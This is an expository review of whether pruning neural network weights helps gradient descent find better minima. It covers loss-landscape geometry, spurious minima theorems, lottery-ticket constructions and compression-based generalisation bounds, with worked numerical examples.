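# Whether removing parameters can make training find better minima: pruning, loss landscapes and overparameterisation

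## Background: networks, loss surfaces and ways of removing weights

Pruning means deleting some of a neural network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers do it mostly to make networks smaller and run them with less computation. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 300 papers and concluded that pruning can shrink a network by a factor of 10 to 100 without significant loss of accuracy. Sometimes the pruned network even makes fewer errors on new data than the original. Since about 1990, researchers have offered versions of the explanation that training finds better values for the weights when there are fewer of them. This seems to conflict with the common finding that large networks do better than small ones.

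### Networks and training

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's output on an example is from the right answer, and the training loss is the average over all the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the training loss in steps. Each step computes the slope of the training loss with respect to every weight, then subtracts from each weight its slope times a small constant, called the step size or learning rate. Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples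 at a time. Two runs on the same data can therefore end differently if they start from different random weights or process the examples in a different order.

Generalisation is a network's performance on data not used in training, and researchers usually measure it as the error rate on a separate test set. A network overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training examples that do not recur in other data.

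### The loss landscape

If a network had only two weights, we could draw its training loss as a hilly surface over a plane, with one horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as the height. A network with 61 million weights has the same kind of surface, with 61 million horizontal directions, though we can't draw it. Training adjusts the weights to move downhill on this surface.

Gradient descent slows wherever the slope of the loss approaches zero in every direction. A point where the slope is zero is a minimum if the loss rises in every direction from it, and a saddle point if the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, illustrate a saddle point with the function 5x² − y², which is level at the origin but rises along x and falls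 along y.

The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, distinguishes the two cases. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, here 10 along x and −2 along y. At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, while at a saddle some are positive and some are negative. Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddles are the main obstacle in large networks. For a random function of many variables, the chance that every direction curves upward at a level point shrinks exponentially with the number of variables, unless the loss there is already close to the lowest possible. In small networks trained on shrunken images, they found, as predicted, that level points with higher error had more directions that curve downward. If the pattern holds for large networks too, training has few bad minima to get stuck in, and much of its slowness comes from the nearly level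 ground around saddles.

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. For a loss with one weight, x, it is the second derivative. The losses 10x² and ½x² both have their minimum at zero, but their second derivatives are 20 and 1. Moving x 0.1 away from the minimum raises the first loss by 0.1 and the second by 0.005.

Sharpness also limits the step size. On the sharp curve the slope at x is 20x, so one step of size η takes x to (1 − 20η)x. With η = 0.09 the multiplier is −0.8, and a run from x = 1 goes to −0.8, 0.64, −0.51 and so on towards zero. With η = 0.11 the multiplier is −1.2, and the run goes to −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 and so on, further out each time. In general, the run diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used the same curvature and step sizes in *Gradient Descent on Neural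 Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* to introduce a surprising observation about real networks. When they trained with gradient descent on the full data set, sharpness tended to climb until it reached about 2/η and then hovered there. For a step size of 0.01, that is a sharpness of about 200. The sharpness of a trained network therefore depends partly on the step size, which matters when comparing a pruned network with a dense one (a network with all its weights).

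### Ways of removing weights

Deleting a weight means setting it to zero and keeping it there. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights have been deleted. Sparsity is the fraction of weights deleted, so at 90% sparsity one weight in ten remains. Most methods delete the weights with the smallest absolute values, and they differ more in when they delete weights than in which ones they delete.

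- Pruning after training takes a finished dense network, deletes weights once and usually retrains the survivors.
- Repeated pruning alternates deletion with more training. Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP), which removes the smallest weights in each round, is the form behind most of the lottery-ticket experiments.
- Pruning at the start fixes the mask before any training, for instance by estimating from one batch of examples how strongly the loss depends on each random initial weight.
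- Dynamic sparse training keeps the network sparse throughout, but from time to time deletes some connections and grows others.

Pruning after training and IMP both begin with the dense network, so the search can use every weight before any are removed. The success of either method therefore cannot show that the deleted weights were unnecessary to the search. Only pruning at the start and dynamic sparse training do without the dense network, and they have been less successful. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, described it as common experience that the sparse networks left by pruning reach lower accuracy when trained from scratch.

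Removing single weights leaves zeros scattered through layers that stay as wide as before, so the network runs little faster on ordinary hardware. Removing whole neurons, or whole filters (the small grids of weights that an image network slides across a picture), takes out entire rows or columns of a weight matrix and leaves a smaller dense network. Evidence about small dense networks therefore applies directly to neuron and filter pruning, but only by analogy to the removal of single weights.

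### Where the claim came from

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla started from the statistical theory of the time, which held that, for a fixed amount of training data, a network with too many weights overfits and one with too few cannot represent the data. They expected pruning to improve generalisation, reduce the number of examples needed and speed up learning.

Their method ranks weights by saliency, the rise in training loss that deleting a weight would cause. At a minimum the slopes are zero, so the method estimates saliency from the curvature, as hu²/2 for a weight of size u with second derivative h. A weight of 0.5 with curvature 2 scores 0.25, and a weight of 0.1 with curvature 100 scores 0.5, so the smaller weight matters more. They tried the method on a network of 2,578 weights that read handwritten and printed digits. After retraining, its error on both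 the training set and the test set stayed almost the same with up to 1,500 weights removed. The evidence that deletion could improve the network was weaker, because accuracy rose only slightly and they had also used the saliencies to redesign the network by hand.

Hassibi and Stork wrote in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993) that overfitting and poor generalisation will result if weights are not removed. *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990) ignores interactions between weights when it estimates how deleting them affects the loss. Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, includes these interactions by using the full Hessian, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. They tested it on a nine-weight network that computes "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), where it removed a weight the network could do without. Choosing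 weights by size or by *Optimal Brain Damage*'s saliency removed one the network needed, and further training could not restore the network's performance.

They also pruned a version of NETtalk, a network that converts text to speech sounds, from 5,546 weights to 1,560. Its test error fell by about a tenth, from 5,259 to 4,701, though they also retrained the network along the way. In a follow-up, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues compared pruning with early stopping, which halts training when error on held-out data is lowest. Optimal Brain Surgeon lowered test error further than early stopping did, but Optimal Brain Damage did not. The benefit depended on which weights they removed, so the number of weights alone could not explain it.

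The idea returned with the large image networks of the 2010s. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, retrained and repeated. This cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, while its error on ImageNet, a dataset with 1.2 million training photographs, went from 42.78% to 42.77%. It also removed more than nine-tenths of the 138 million weights in VGG-16, a larger classifier, whose error went from 31.50% to 31.34%. Making AlexNet's layers narrower instead raised its error to 47.18% at 13.8 million weights.

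At two of the milder settings on AlexNet's curve, the pruned network was slightly more accurate than the original. Han and colleagues believed this was "due to pruning finding the right capacity of the network", which reduced overfitting. Later writers have relied on this explanation more than the evidence justifies. It is a conjecture about two points on a graph, and the experiment did not isolate capacity. The original AlexNet took 75 hours to train and the pruned network another 173 hours to retrain, so the extra training alone might have produced the gain.

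A year later, Han, Mao and colleagues (2016) set out the full case for pruning as an aid to training in *DSD*. Dense-sparse-dense training deletes 25% to 50% of the weights in most networks, retrains the rest, then restores the deleted weights at zero and retrains the full network. They reported less variance between runs and "significantly better minima", with lower loss on both training and validation data. They conjectured several reasons for the better minima, including that sparsity moves training into a lower-dimensional space with a smoother loss surface.

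The support for these statements is uneven. The paper did not measure smoothness. Its variance figures come from retraining a single trained network sixteen times, which gave a standard deviation in test error of 0.03 percentage points, against 0.04 for ordinary retraining. All sixteen runs began from the same weights, so they don't show whether the method reduces variation between different random starts. For the lower error, the paper did include a control, which continued training the dense network for about as long at a lower step size. On the four ImageNet networks, this alone produced roughly 30% to 84% of the improvement, so the part left for the sparse phase to explain is much smaller than the headline improvement. The final network is dense, so any benefit from the sparse phase did not depend on the finished network being small.

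### The puzzle and the three claims

The 1990 digit network had 2,578 weights and about 9,300 training examples, whereas AlexNet had about fifty weights for every training image. Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have enough weights to fit their training data almost perfectly, and among such networks larger ones often generalise better than smaller ones (the pattern called double descent). Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) noted in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* that this seems to contradict the effect of pruning. If size helps, removing weights should raise test error, yet over a range of sparsities it lowers it. According to Hoefler and colleagues, accuracy usually rises a little as the first weights are removed, stays level over a long stretch, then collapses.

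There is also a reasonable case that extra weights help training find good minima. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) presents the view that overparameterisation smooths the loss landscape, so that gradient descent reliably reaches good solutions. This is close to the reverse of the conjecture in *DSD*. Large networks may also be compatible with simple solutions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cites a result that if some narrow network can express the target function, a typical larger one will generalise well, so the existence of a small solution does not mean that training a small network is the best way to find it.

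Three separate claims are in play, and each needs its own evidence.

- Easier landscape: deleting weights during training makes the loss surface easier to search, so that training reaches a low loss faster or more dependably.
- Less variation: runs from different random starts agree more closely when the network is sparse.
- Better generalisation: the sparse network makes fewer errors on new data than a dense network that had comparable training.

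None of them implies the others. Runs could agree closely because they all end up equally bad, and a network could be harder to train yet generalise better because it cannot fit mislabelled examples.

A "better minimum" can mean a point with lower training loss, one with lower test error, or a flatter one. These can differ, since training loss can rise while test error falls. When Le Cun and colleagues cut a whole layer from an earlier digit network, halving its weights, the squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half on the test set, but the network misread a smaller share of test digits. Jin and colleagues pruned VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). At the sparsity with the best validation error, the pruned network had a lower training loss than the dense one. At 99.08% sparsity, it had a higher training loss but still generalised better.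 Only the result at the milder sparsity supports the claim that pruning helped training find a lower point.

Flatness is the loosest of the three senses. Flat minima tend to generalise well, and *SAFE* (2025), a paper on finding sparse and flat minima, starts from this correlation. It also cites work linking very sparse networks to sharper landscapes, which is the opposite of what the smoothing conjecture predicts. Cohen and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that sharpness has any connection with generalisation. Wang (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, gives a theoretical reason for such caution: in two-layer networks, whether keeping sharpness below the stability threshold guarantees low test error can depend on how the neurons are connected. It gives no useful guarantee for fully connected networks with high-dimensional inputs spread over a sphere, but it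 does for networks in which each neuron receives only a small patch of the input.

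## Theory of the loss surface: what deleting weights can and cannot do to it

Some consequences of deleting weights follow from geometry alone and hold for every network. They limit how pruning could make the loss surface easier to search.

### The slice and its curvature

Fixing some weights at zero confines training to a slice of the weight space. With two weights, for example, the loss is a surface over a plane, and deleting one weight leaves only the surface's profile along a line. Every point on the slice is also in the full space, so the lowest training loss on the slice is never below the lowest in the full space. When the pruned VGG-16 of Jin and colleagues reached a lower training loss than the dense network, the dense network could have matched it with the same surviving weights and zeros for the rest, but its training had not found that point. So deleting weights can lower the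 training loss only by making good points easier to find. It might also lower the error on new data, but this argument applies only to training loss.

At any point on the slice, the pruned network's Hessian is a principal submatrix of the full Hessian: the same matrix with the rows and columns of the deleted weights removed. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, its largest eigenvalue is never above that of the full Hessian, and its smallest is never below, because the slice has fewer directions in which the loss can curve.

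Suppose the Hessian of a two-weight network's loss has rows (2, 2) and (2, −1) at a point where the gradient is zero. Its eigenvalues are 3 and −2, so the point is a saddle. Deleting the second weight leaves a Hessian with the single entry 2. The point is now a minimum and its sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, has fallen from 3 to 2, but training can no longer move in the directions that would lower the loss. Deletion can also create a stationary point where the full loss had a nonzero gradient, because the slope along the deleted weight no longer counts.

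Interlacing compares two Hessians at the same point, but deleting nonzero weights moves the network away from the dense minimum, and retraining moves the surviving weights further. Suppose sharpness is 10 at the dense minimum, and retraining ends at a point where the full Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 50. Interlacing then guarantees only that the pruned network's sharpness is at most 50, so it could be up to five times as sharp as the dense one. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness tends to climb to about 2/η, where η is the step size. If sparse networks behave the same way, a pruned and a dense network trained with the same step size could end up about equally sharp. Finding out which minimum is flatter therefore requires measuring both.

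### A trap on the slice

The function f(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)² + 0.3x shows how deleting a parameter can turn a saddle point into a local minimum where training can get stuck. The first term is zero on a circle of radius 1 and positive elsewhere, so it forms a ring-shaped valley. The second term tilts the valley, putting its lowest point near x = −1.04, y = 0, where f is about −0.31.

Deleting y by fixing it at zero leaves the function (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, which has two minima. The good one is still near x = −1.04, and there is a poor one near x = 0.96, where the loss is about 0.29. Between them the loss rises to about 1.01, so gradient descent with small steps from x = 0.5 ends at the poor minimum.

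In the plane, the same point is a saddle. The slope is zero in both directions and the curvature along x is about 7.06, but along y it is 4(x² − 1), or about −0.31. A run with even a slightly non-zero y moves round the ring to the good minimum, the only minimum in the plane. With a step size of 0.05, y grows by about 1.6% per step near the saddle, so going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 150 steps. Sharpness at the point is 7.06 with or without y, so measuring it would not reveal that deleting y had removed the direction of escape.

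Deleting a weight can also remove a poor local minimum. The function x² + 3y⁴ − 10y³ + 9y² is zero at its best minimum, the origin, and about 1.69 at a poor local minimum where x = 0 and y = 1.5. Deleting y fixes it at zero and leaves x², whose only minimum is at x = 0. This helps because the best value of y was already zero. Someone who prunes a network before training it does not know which weights have a best value of zero.

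### Width and spurious minima

We cannot tell from geometry alone which of these effects is more common in neural networks. The clearest theorems are about spurious minima in two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer of neurons between the inputs and the outputs. A spurious minimum is a local minimum where the loss is higher than the lowest attainable.

Safran and Shamir (2017) proved in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that small networks can have spurious minima even in very favourable conditions. Their networks add up the outputs of ReLU neurons, which turn negative values into zero. The correct outputs come from a fixed target network of the same type, whose neurons have weight vectors of length one at right angles to each other. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the loss is the average squared error over all possible inputs,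 so there is no shortage of data. A trained network with as many neurons as the target can match it exactly, yet the loss surface has spurious minima for every size from 6 to 20 neurons.

Safran and Shamir's proof is computer-assisted. They ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a point with a loss well above zero. Then, using arithmetic of guaranteed precision, they checked that the slope was small enough, and the curvature positive enough in every direction, for a true minimum to lie within a tiny distance. In the bad local minimum they found for six neurons, five neurons each point mainly along a different target neuron and together approximate the sixth. The remaining neuron points away from the sixth target.

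They then ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a spurious minimum.

| Neurons in the target | Trained network has the same number | One more | Two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

For the 18-neuron target, deleting two neurons from a 20-neuron network before training would raise the share of failed runs from 0% to 90%, even though the smaller network can still represent the target exactly. This is strong evidence against the idea that removing surplus neurons makes good minima easier to find, at least for small, randomly initialised networks of this form.

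*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) partly explains why adding neurons can remove spurious minima. If a network is stuck at a spurious minimum, splitting one neuron into two that point the same way and add up to the original leaves the output unchanged. But the two halves can now move in opposite directions, which changes their sum only on inputs where one half is active and the other is not. Safran and colleagues proved that, for at least one neuron, some such movement lowers the loss, so the split turns the minimum into a saddle. The theorem assumes that the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors add up to no more than the number of target neurons. Every minimum they found by gradient descent, in networks of 6 to 100 neurons, met this condition. The theorem does not rule out new spurious minima that exist only in the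 larger network.

Adding one neuron does not always remove spurious minima. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied families of spurious minima that share a symmetry. In the most symmetric family, one extra neuron turns every minimum into a saddle. Another family exists whenever the target has six or more neurons. It survives one extra neuron if the target has eight or more, but disappears with two extra neurons. Arjevani and Field used Cauchy's interlacing theorem to prove that the new downhill directions exist, which is the slice argument in reverse. These directions can be very shallow. In the most symmetric family, for example, the curvature is only about −0.0075 when the number of inputs is large, so gradient descent may take a long time to leave the saddle.

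These results favour the larger network at the start of training, but not necessarily close to a solution. Safran and colleagues proved that, when the trained network has exactly as many neurons as the target, the surface around every global minimum (a point with the lowest loss attainable) is convex, with a curvature of at least 0.09 in every direction. With any extra neurons, there are points arbitrarily close to a global minimum where the surface curves downward in some direction, although from most directions it still slopes towards the minimum. In this model, extra neurons help gradient descent get near a solution, and removing them afterwards can leave a better-shaped surface around it. This fits the general experience that pruning a trained network works better than pruning an untrained one.

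Another group of theorems assumes a finite set of training examples with almost arbitrary labels, instead of a target network. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that training only the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network by gradient descent brings the training loss to zero if no two inputs are parallel and the hidden layer is wide enough. The width their proof requires grows as the sixth power of the number of examples, so for 1,000 examples it is of the order of 10¹⁸ neurons, before other factors.

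The proof tracks the network's predictions instead of its weights. If u is the list of predictions on the training examples and y is the list of labels, then u changes at the rate H(y − u) when training takes very small steps. H is a square matrix with one row and one column per example, and each entry depends on how similar two inputs are and how many neurons are active on both. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some positive number, the error shrinks exponentially. In a very wide network, each neuron's weights have to move only slightly to change the output a lot, so few neurons switch between active and inactive, and H stays close to its starting value.

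*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proves a similar result for deep networks and stochastic gradient descent. It shows that the loss surface is almost convex near the random starting point if the width exceeds a polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two examples. The paper acknowledges that this polynomial is too large for practical networks. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) reduces the requirement to a number of weights proportional to the number of examples, and proves that this rate is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor.

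Heavy pruning can still leave a network with at least one weight per training example. After Han and colleagues pruned AlexNet, it had more than five weights per training image. But these theorems cover dense networks and give sufficient conditions, so a narrower or sparser network may train well without meeting them.

### Sparse networks with full width

Deleting single weights leaves a layer as wide as before, so theorems about width do not establish what happens to the loss surface. *On the Landscape of One-hidden-layer Sparse Networks and Beyond* (Lin, Sun and Zhang, 2022) studies this case directly by looking for spurious valleys. The weight settings with loss at or below a given level form one or more separate connected regions. A spurious valley is a region in which the loss never gets close to the lowest value attainable. Every path from such a region to the best solutions must rise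 above that level. If a surface has no spurious valleys, some path leads from any starting point towards the lowest loss without rising above the starting loss.

A sparse first layer does not create spurious valleys if the final layer is dense and the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. This result also assumes that the training inputs differ from one another in every feature and that each hidden neuron keeps a connection to at least one input. It covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, but not ReLU.

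To see why it holds, suppose a network has 400 hidden neurons, 400 training examples and some first-layer weights fixed at zero. Put the neurons' outputs in a table with one row per example and one column per neuron. For almost every setting of the remaining first-layer weights, the rows are linearly independent, so a dense final layer can combine the neurons' outputs to produce any labels. The squared loss is convex in the final layer's weights, so moving them in a straight line towards that perfect fit never raises the loss.

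Lin and colleagues also found conditions under which narrower networks with a dense final layer have no spurious valleys. If the activation function is a polynomial, the width required depends on its degree and on how many inputs each neuron receives, and need not grow with the number of training examples. A linear network of this kind, whose neurons add up their inputs without a non-linear function, has no spurious valleys if, for example, it has a single output, or if each group of neurons receiving the same inputs has at least as many neurons as inputs. For deep sparse networks, they proved a weaker version of the main result. This version requires every output to stay connected to at least as many neurons in the last hidden layer as there are training examples.

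A sparse final layer can make the argument fail at any width. Their counterexample uses three inputs, three outputs and two linear hidden neurons, A and B. A receives inputs 1 and 2 and feeds outputs 1 and 2. B receives inputs 2 and 3 and feeds outputs 2 and 3. Each of the three training examples has one input set to 1 and the others to 0. The following targets satisfy the theorem's conditions.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
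|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose training has set A to respond with 1 to each of its inputs, and B to respond with 1 to input 2 and 0 to input 3. A matches the target for output 1 exactly. For output 2, A contributes 2 on the first two examples and B adds the missing 10 on the second. B's connection to output 3 has weight zero, so output 3 is always 0, and the loss (half the sum of squared errors) is 2.

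To improve output 3, B has to respond to input 3 by some small amount p, and its connection to output 3 has to grow from zero to some small q. That lowers the loss by about 2pq. But B's new response also reaches output 2 on the third example, which adds 50p² to the loss, and B's old response now reaches output 3 on the second example, which adds q²/2. Together these additions are at least 10pq, so every small move towards a better output 3 raises the loss. In a much better solution, with a loss of about 0.35, A produces output 2 without B, which makes output 1 somewhat less accurate but lets B produce output 3.

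Hundreds of other neurons in the hidden layer would make no difference, because they have no connections to these three outputs. The same trap exists when the neurons are linear, even though dense linear networks have no spurious valleys. Lin and colleagues therefore advise pruning the final layer only lightly.

The example proves that sparsity can make the surface worse, but it doesn't show how often training ends in a bad region. Other researchers have investigated this by searching for downhill paths out of trained sparse networks. Lin and colleagues trained five-layer networks with 400 neurons in each hidden layer on 400 examples, keeping the final layer dense. Training loss came close to zero at every sparsity they tried, but sparser networks usually took much longer to get there, so training can be slow even on a surface without valleys.

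### How small a subspace can still reach low loss

Pruning experiments often show that training can succeed with a small fraction of the weights. One kind of theory explains this by counting dimensions. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost certainly crosses a given plane but misses a given line. Whether two randomly placed flat objects meet depends on whether their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space.

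Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, applied this idea to the region of weight space where the training loss is below some target. They trained networks inside random flat subspaces that passed through the starting point. A subspace with 500 dimensions has only 500 adjustable numbers, but each one moves all of the network's weights. As the number of dimensions grew, the chance of reaching the target loss jumped from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

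The theory predicts where the jump occurs. Projecting the low-loss region onto a sphere around the starting point gives the set of directions from that point that lead to the region. The Gaussian width of this set is half its extent along a random Gaussian vector, averaged over many such vectors. The squared width, s, behaves like a dimension, so in a network with D weights, a random subspace needs about D − s dimensions to meet the region. A theorem by Yehoram Gordon shows that a subspace with fewer dimensions almost certainly misses it. The guarantee is weaker for a subspace with more dimensions, because it covers only a filled-in version of the region unless the region is suitably convex.

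Suppose the loss is bowl-shaped, its Hessian has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the target loss is ε, and training starts at distance R from the minimum. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid with radius rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ) in direction i, and s is at least roughly the sum of rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²) over all directions. A direction adds nearly 1 to this sum if rᵢ is much larger than R, and nearly 0 if it is much smaller.

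For example, a network might have 1,000 weights, with 900 flat directions of curvature 0.001 and 100 sharp ones of curvature 10. With a target loss of 0.05 and a starting distance of 1, each flat direction contributes about 0.99 to s and each sharp one about 0.01, so s is about 892 and roughly 108 dimensions are enough. If the starting distance is 10, each flat direction contributes only 0.5 and the requirement rises to about 550. Lowering the target loss to 0.0005 while keeping the starting distance at 1 has the same effect.

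In the experiments, too, reaching a lower loss took more dimensions, and starting from a better point reduced the number needed. After Larsen and colleagues trained networks for a few steps in the full space, the networks could reach high accuracy in smaller subspaces. When they built the subspace from the main directions of a complete training run, 20 to 60 dimensions were enough for full accuracy in networks of about 20,000 to 270,000 weights, but this requires training the full network first.

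The theory explains why few dimensions can be enough, but it does not show that few are better than many, because the chance that a random subspace meets the low-loss region never falls as dimensions are added. Even when the subspace contains a good point, gradient descent still has to find it. The theory also concerns random subspaces, which mix all the weights, whereas a pruning mask sets particular weights to zero.

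*How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the argument to pruning a trained network. It replaces R with the distance the network moves when weights are deleted, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of the deleted weights. The share of weights that must remain is then at least 1 − s/D. In the 1,000-weight example, about 11% of the weights must remain if the distance is 1, and about 55% if it is 10. Deleting the smallest weights keeps this distance short, which is a reason to prune by size.

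Across eight combinations of network and image data set, the predicted limits were within about half a percentage point of the measured ones. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 both were 0.8%, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 the prediction was 1.5% and the measurement 2.0%. The agreement depends on Zhang and colleagues having trained the networks with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushed most of them close to zero before pruning. When the deleted weights are larger, the gap between their upper and lower bounds on the limit widens. The argument also assumes that the slice has a random orientation, but a mask based on the sizes of the trained weights doesn't produce one.

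The formula links flatness to pruning because longer radii in the low-loss region allow more deletion. Zhang and colleagues measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues, and prove that a small trace makes the lower limit small. The converse does not hold, because one enormous eigenvalue among a thousand makes the trace large but affects only one dimension. A network can therefore be very sharp in one direction and still easy to prune. More importantly, the result concerns the minimum that the dense network has already found, so it does not imply that deleting weights leads training to a flatter one.

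### Choosing a mask instead of training

Under the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, deleting weights can replace training entirely, because a large enough network with random weights contains a subnetwork that is accurate without training. This is a stronger property than being a winning ticket, whose weights still have to be trained. According to *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (Ferré, Giroire et al., 2026), Malach et al. gave the first rigorous proof in 2020, and Pensia et al. and Orseau et al. soon reduced how large the random network has to be.

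The key step is to build each target weight out of random ones. Suppose the target is 0.37 and the random numbers available are 0.52, −0.31, 0.18, 0.74 and −0.45. Keeping the first three and deleting the others gives a sum of 0.39. Five numbers have 32 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so the best available sum gets closer to the target very quickly as numbers are added. The construction needs only on the order of log(1/ε) random numbers to come within ε of the target. In a whole network, it replaces each target weight with a small bundle of random connections, and the mask specifies which of them to keep. Pensia and colleagues also proved that this logarithmic growth is essentially the best possible for networks of fixed depth.

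The parent network therefore has to be larger than the network it imitates, though only by a modest factor when the mask can delete single weights. Deleting only whole neurons requires a much larger parent. Ferré and colleagues studied how a random parent with one hidden layer, whose output weights are all 1, can approximate the simplest target, a single ReLU neuron with d inputs. To come within ε of the target by deleting neurons, the parent needs a number of neurons at least proportional to d/ε, unless its width is exponential in d. If single weights can be deleted, it needs only about d log(d/ε) neurons. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the first requirement by 100 and at most doubles the second.

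The gap arises because neuron pruning leaves each remaining neuron's random direction unchanged. Each ReLU neuron has a kink, where its output changes from flat to sloping. To approximate the target, at least one remaining neuron must have its kink within about ε of the target's kink, and the other kinks must cancel out. The lower bound still grows as 1/ε when the output weights are random too. It does not apply to neuron pruning followed by retraining, since retraining can move the kinks.

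These theorems prove that a good mask exists, but finding it is a separate problem. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) regard existence as settled and the search as the main difficulty. They built on edge-popup, a method that freezes the random weights, gives each one a score, and trains the scores by gradient descent. The mask keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Edge-popup needs each layer's sparsity to be set in advance, and even a small three-layer network with 950 weights has more than 18 million possible combinations of layer sparsities. Double-scoring adds a second set of scores, called dummy scores, that compete with the first for places in the mask, so training also determines how many real weights each layer keeps.

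Christopherson and colleagues tested the methods on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, using networks with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. With 90% of the weights deleted and the rest left untrained, a random mask gave 8.9% accuracy, about the level of guessing, while edge-popup reached 77.7% and double-scoring 78.0%. Masks from iterative magnitude pruning reached 64.2% when they reset the remaining weights to their original random values. So the pattern of deletions can hold much of what a network has learned.

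This is the most literal sense in which deleting weights can produce a good network, but it does not make the search smaller. Edge-popup trains one score for every weight in the parent, and double-scoring stores two. The search space is therefore at least as large as in ordinary training, and the parent is larger than the network it approximates.

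## Theory of generalisation: guarantees for small and compressible networks

A good pruning mask may be as hard to find as good weights, but the pruned network takes less information to describe. Learning theory can use a short description to guarantee a limit on the network's error on new data. These guarantees are the main theoretical reason to expect pruning to improve generalisation.

### Capacity

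Pruning researchers in the early 1990s reasoned that a network with fewer weights can fit fewer chance patterns. The classical measure of this ability is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a type of model can sort into two classes in every possible way. A straight line can split three points in all eight ways if they form a triangle, but it cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so its VC dimension is 3. For ReLU networks, the VC dimension grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers.

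A model that fits far more examples than its VC dimension is unlikely to have done so by chance, so its error on new data should also be low. Most modern networks have too many weights for this argument to apply. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that capacity bounds for large language models are often vacuous, meaning they rule out no error rate. A vacuous bound does not imply that a model will generalise poorly. The pruning literature also uses the term "capacity" vaguely. Jin and colleagues point out that Han and colleagues used it to explain pruning's gains without defining it.

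### A bound from counting bits

Description length is a more flexible measure than the number of weights. Suppose someone fixes a network before seeing any data and then tests it on m random examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error on those examples is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2mt²).

Training breaks this assumption because it chooses the network after seeing the examples. But if every network it could choose has a description of K bits, there are at most 2^K candidates. The chance that any of them looks better than it is by more than t is then at most 2^K × e^(−2mt²). This falls below 1 when t passes √(K ln 2 / 2m), and then shrinks very quickly. So, with high probability and leaving out a small confidence term,

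test error ≤ training error + √(K ln 2 / 2m).

A fully connected network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and 10 outputs has 266,200 weights. In this example, it is trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. Each weight takes 5 bits to store if it is rounded to one of 32 values.

| Network | Bits for the values | Bits for the mask | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,331,000 | 0 | 2.77 |
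| 3.6% of weights kept, mask chosen using the data | 47,900 | 59,500 | 0.79 |
| 3.6% of weights kept, random mask fixed in advance | 47,900 | 0 | 0.53 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 2.77 on the gap guarantees nothing. The bound of 0.79 is weak, because it means that if the pruned and rounded network makes no training errors, its test error is at most 79%, compared with 90% for guessing. Networks of this kind typically misclassify about 2% of test digits. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the whole description would have to fit into about 1,700 bits, or roughly 350 weights if the mask took no bits.

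Encoding the mask takes more bits than encoding the values of the remaining weights, because there are about 2^59,500 ways to choose 9,583 weights out of 266,200. A random mask fixed in advance doesn't need to be encoded, but the network may then fit the training data less well, which would raise the training-error term in the bound.

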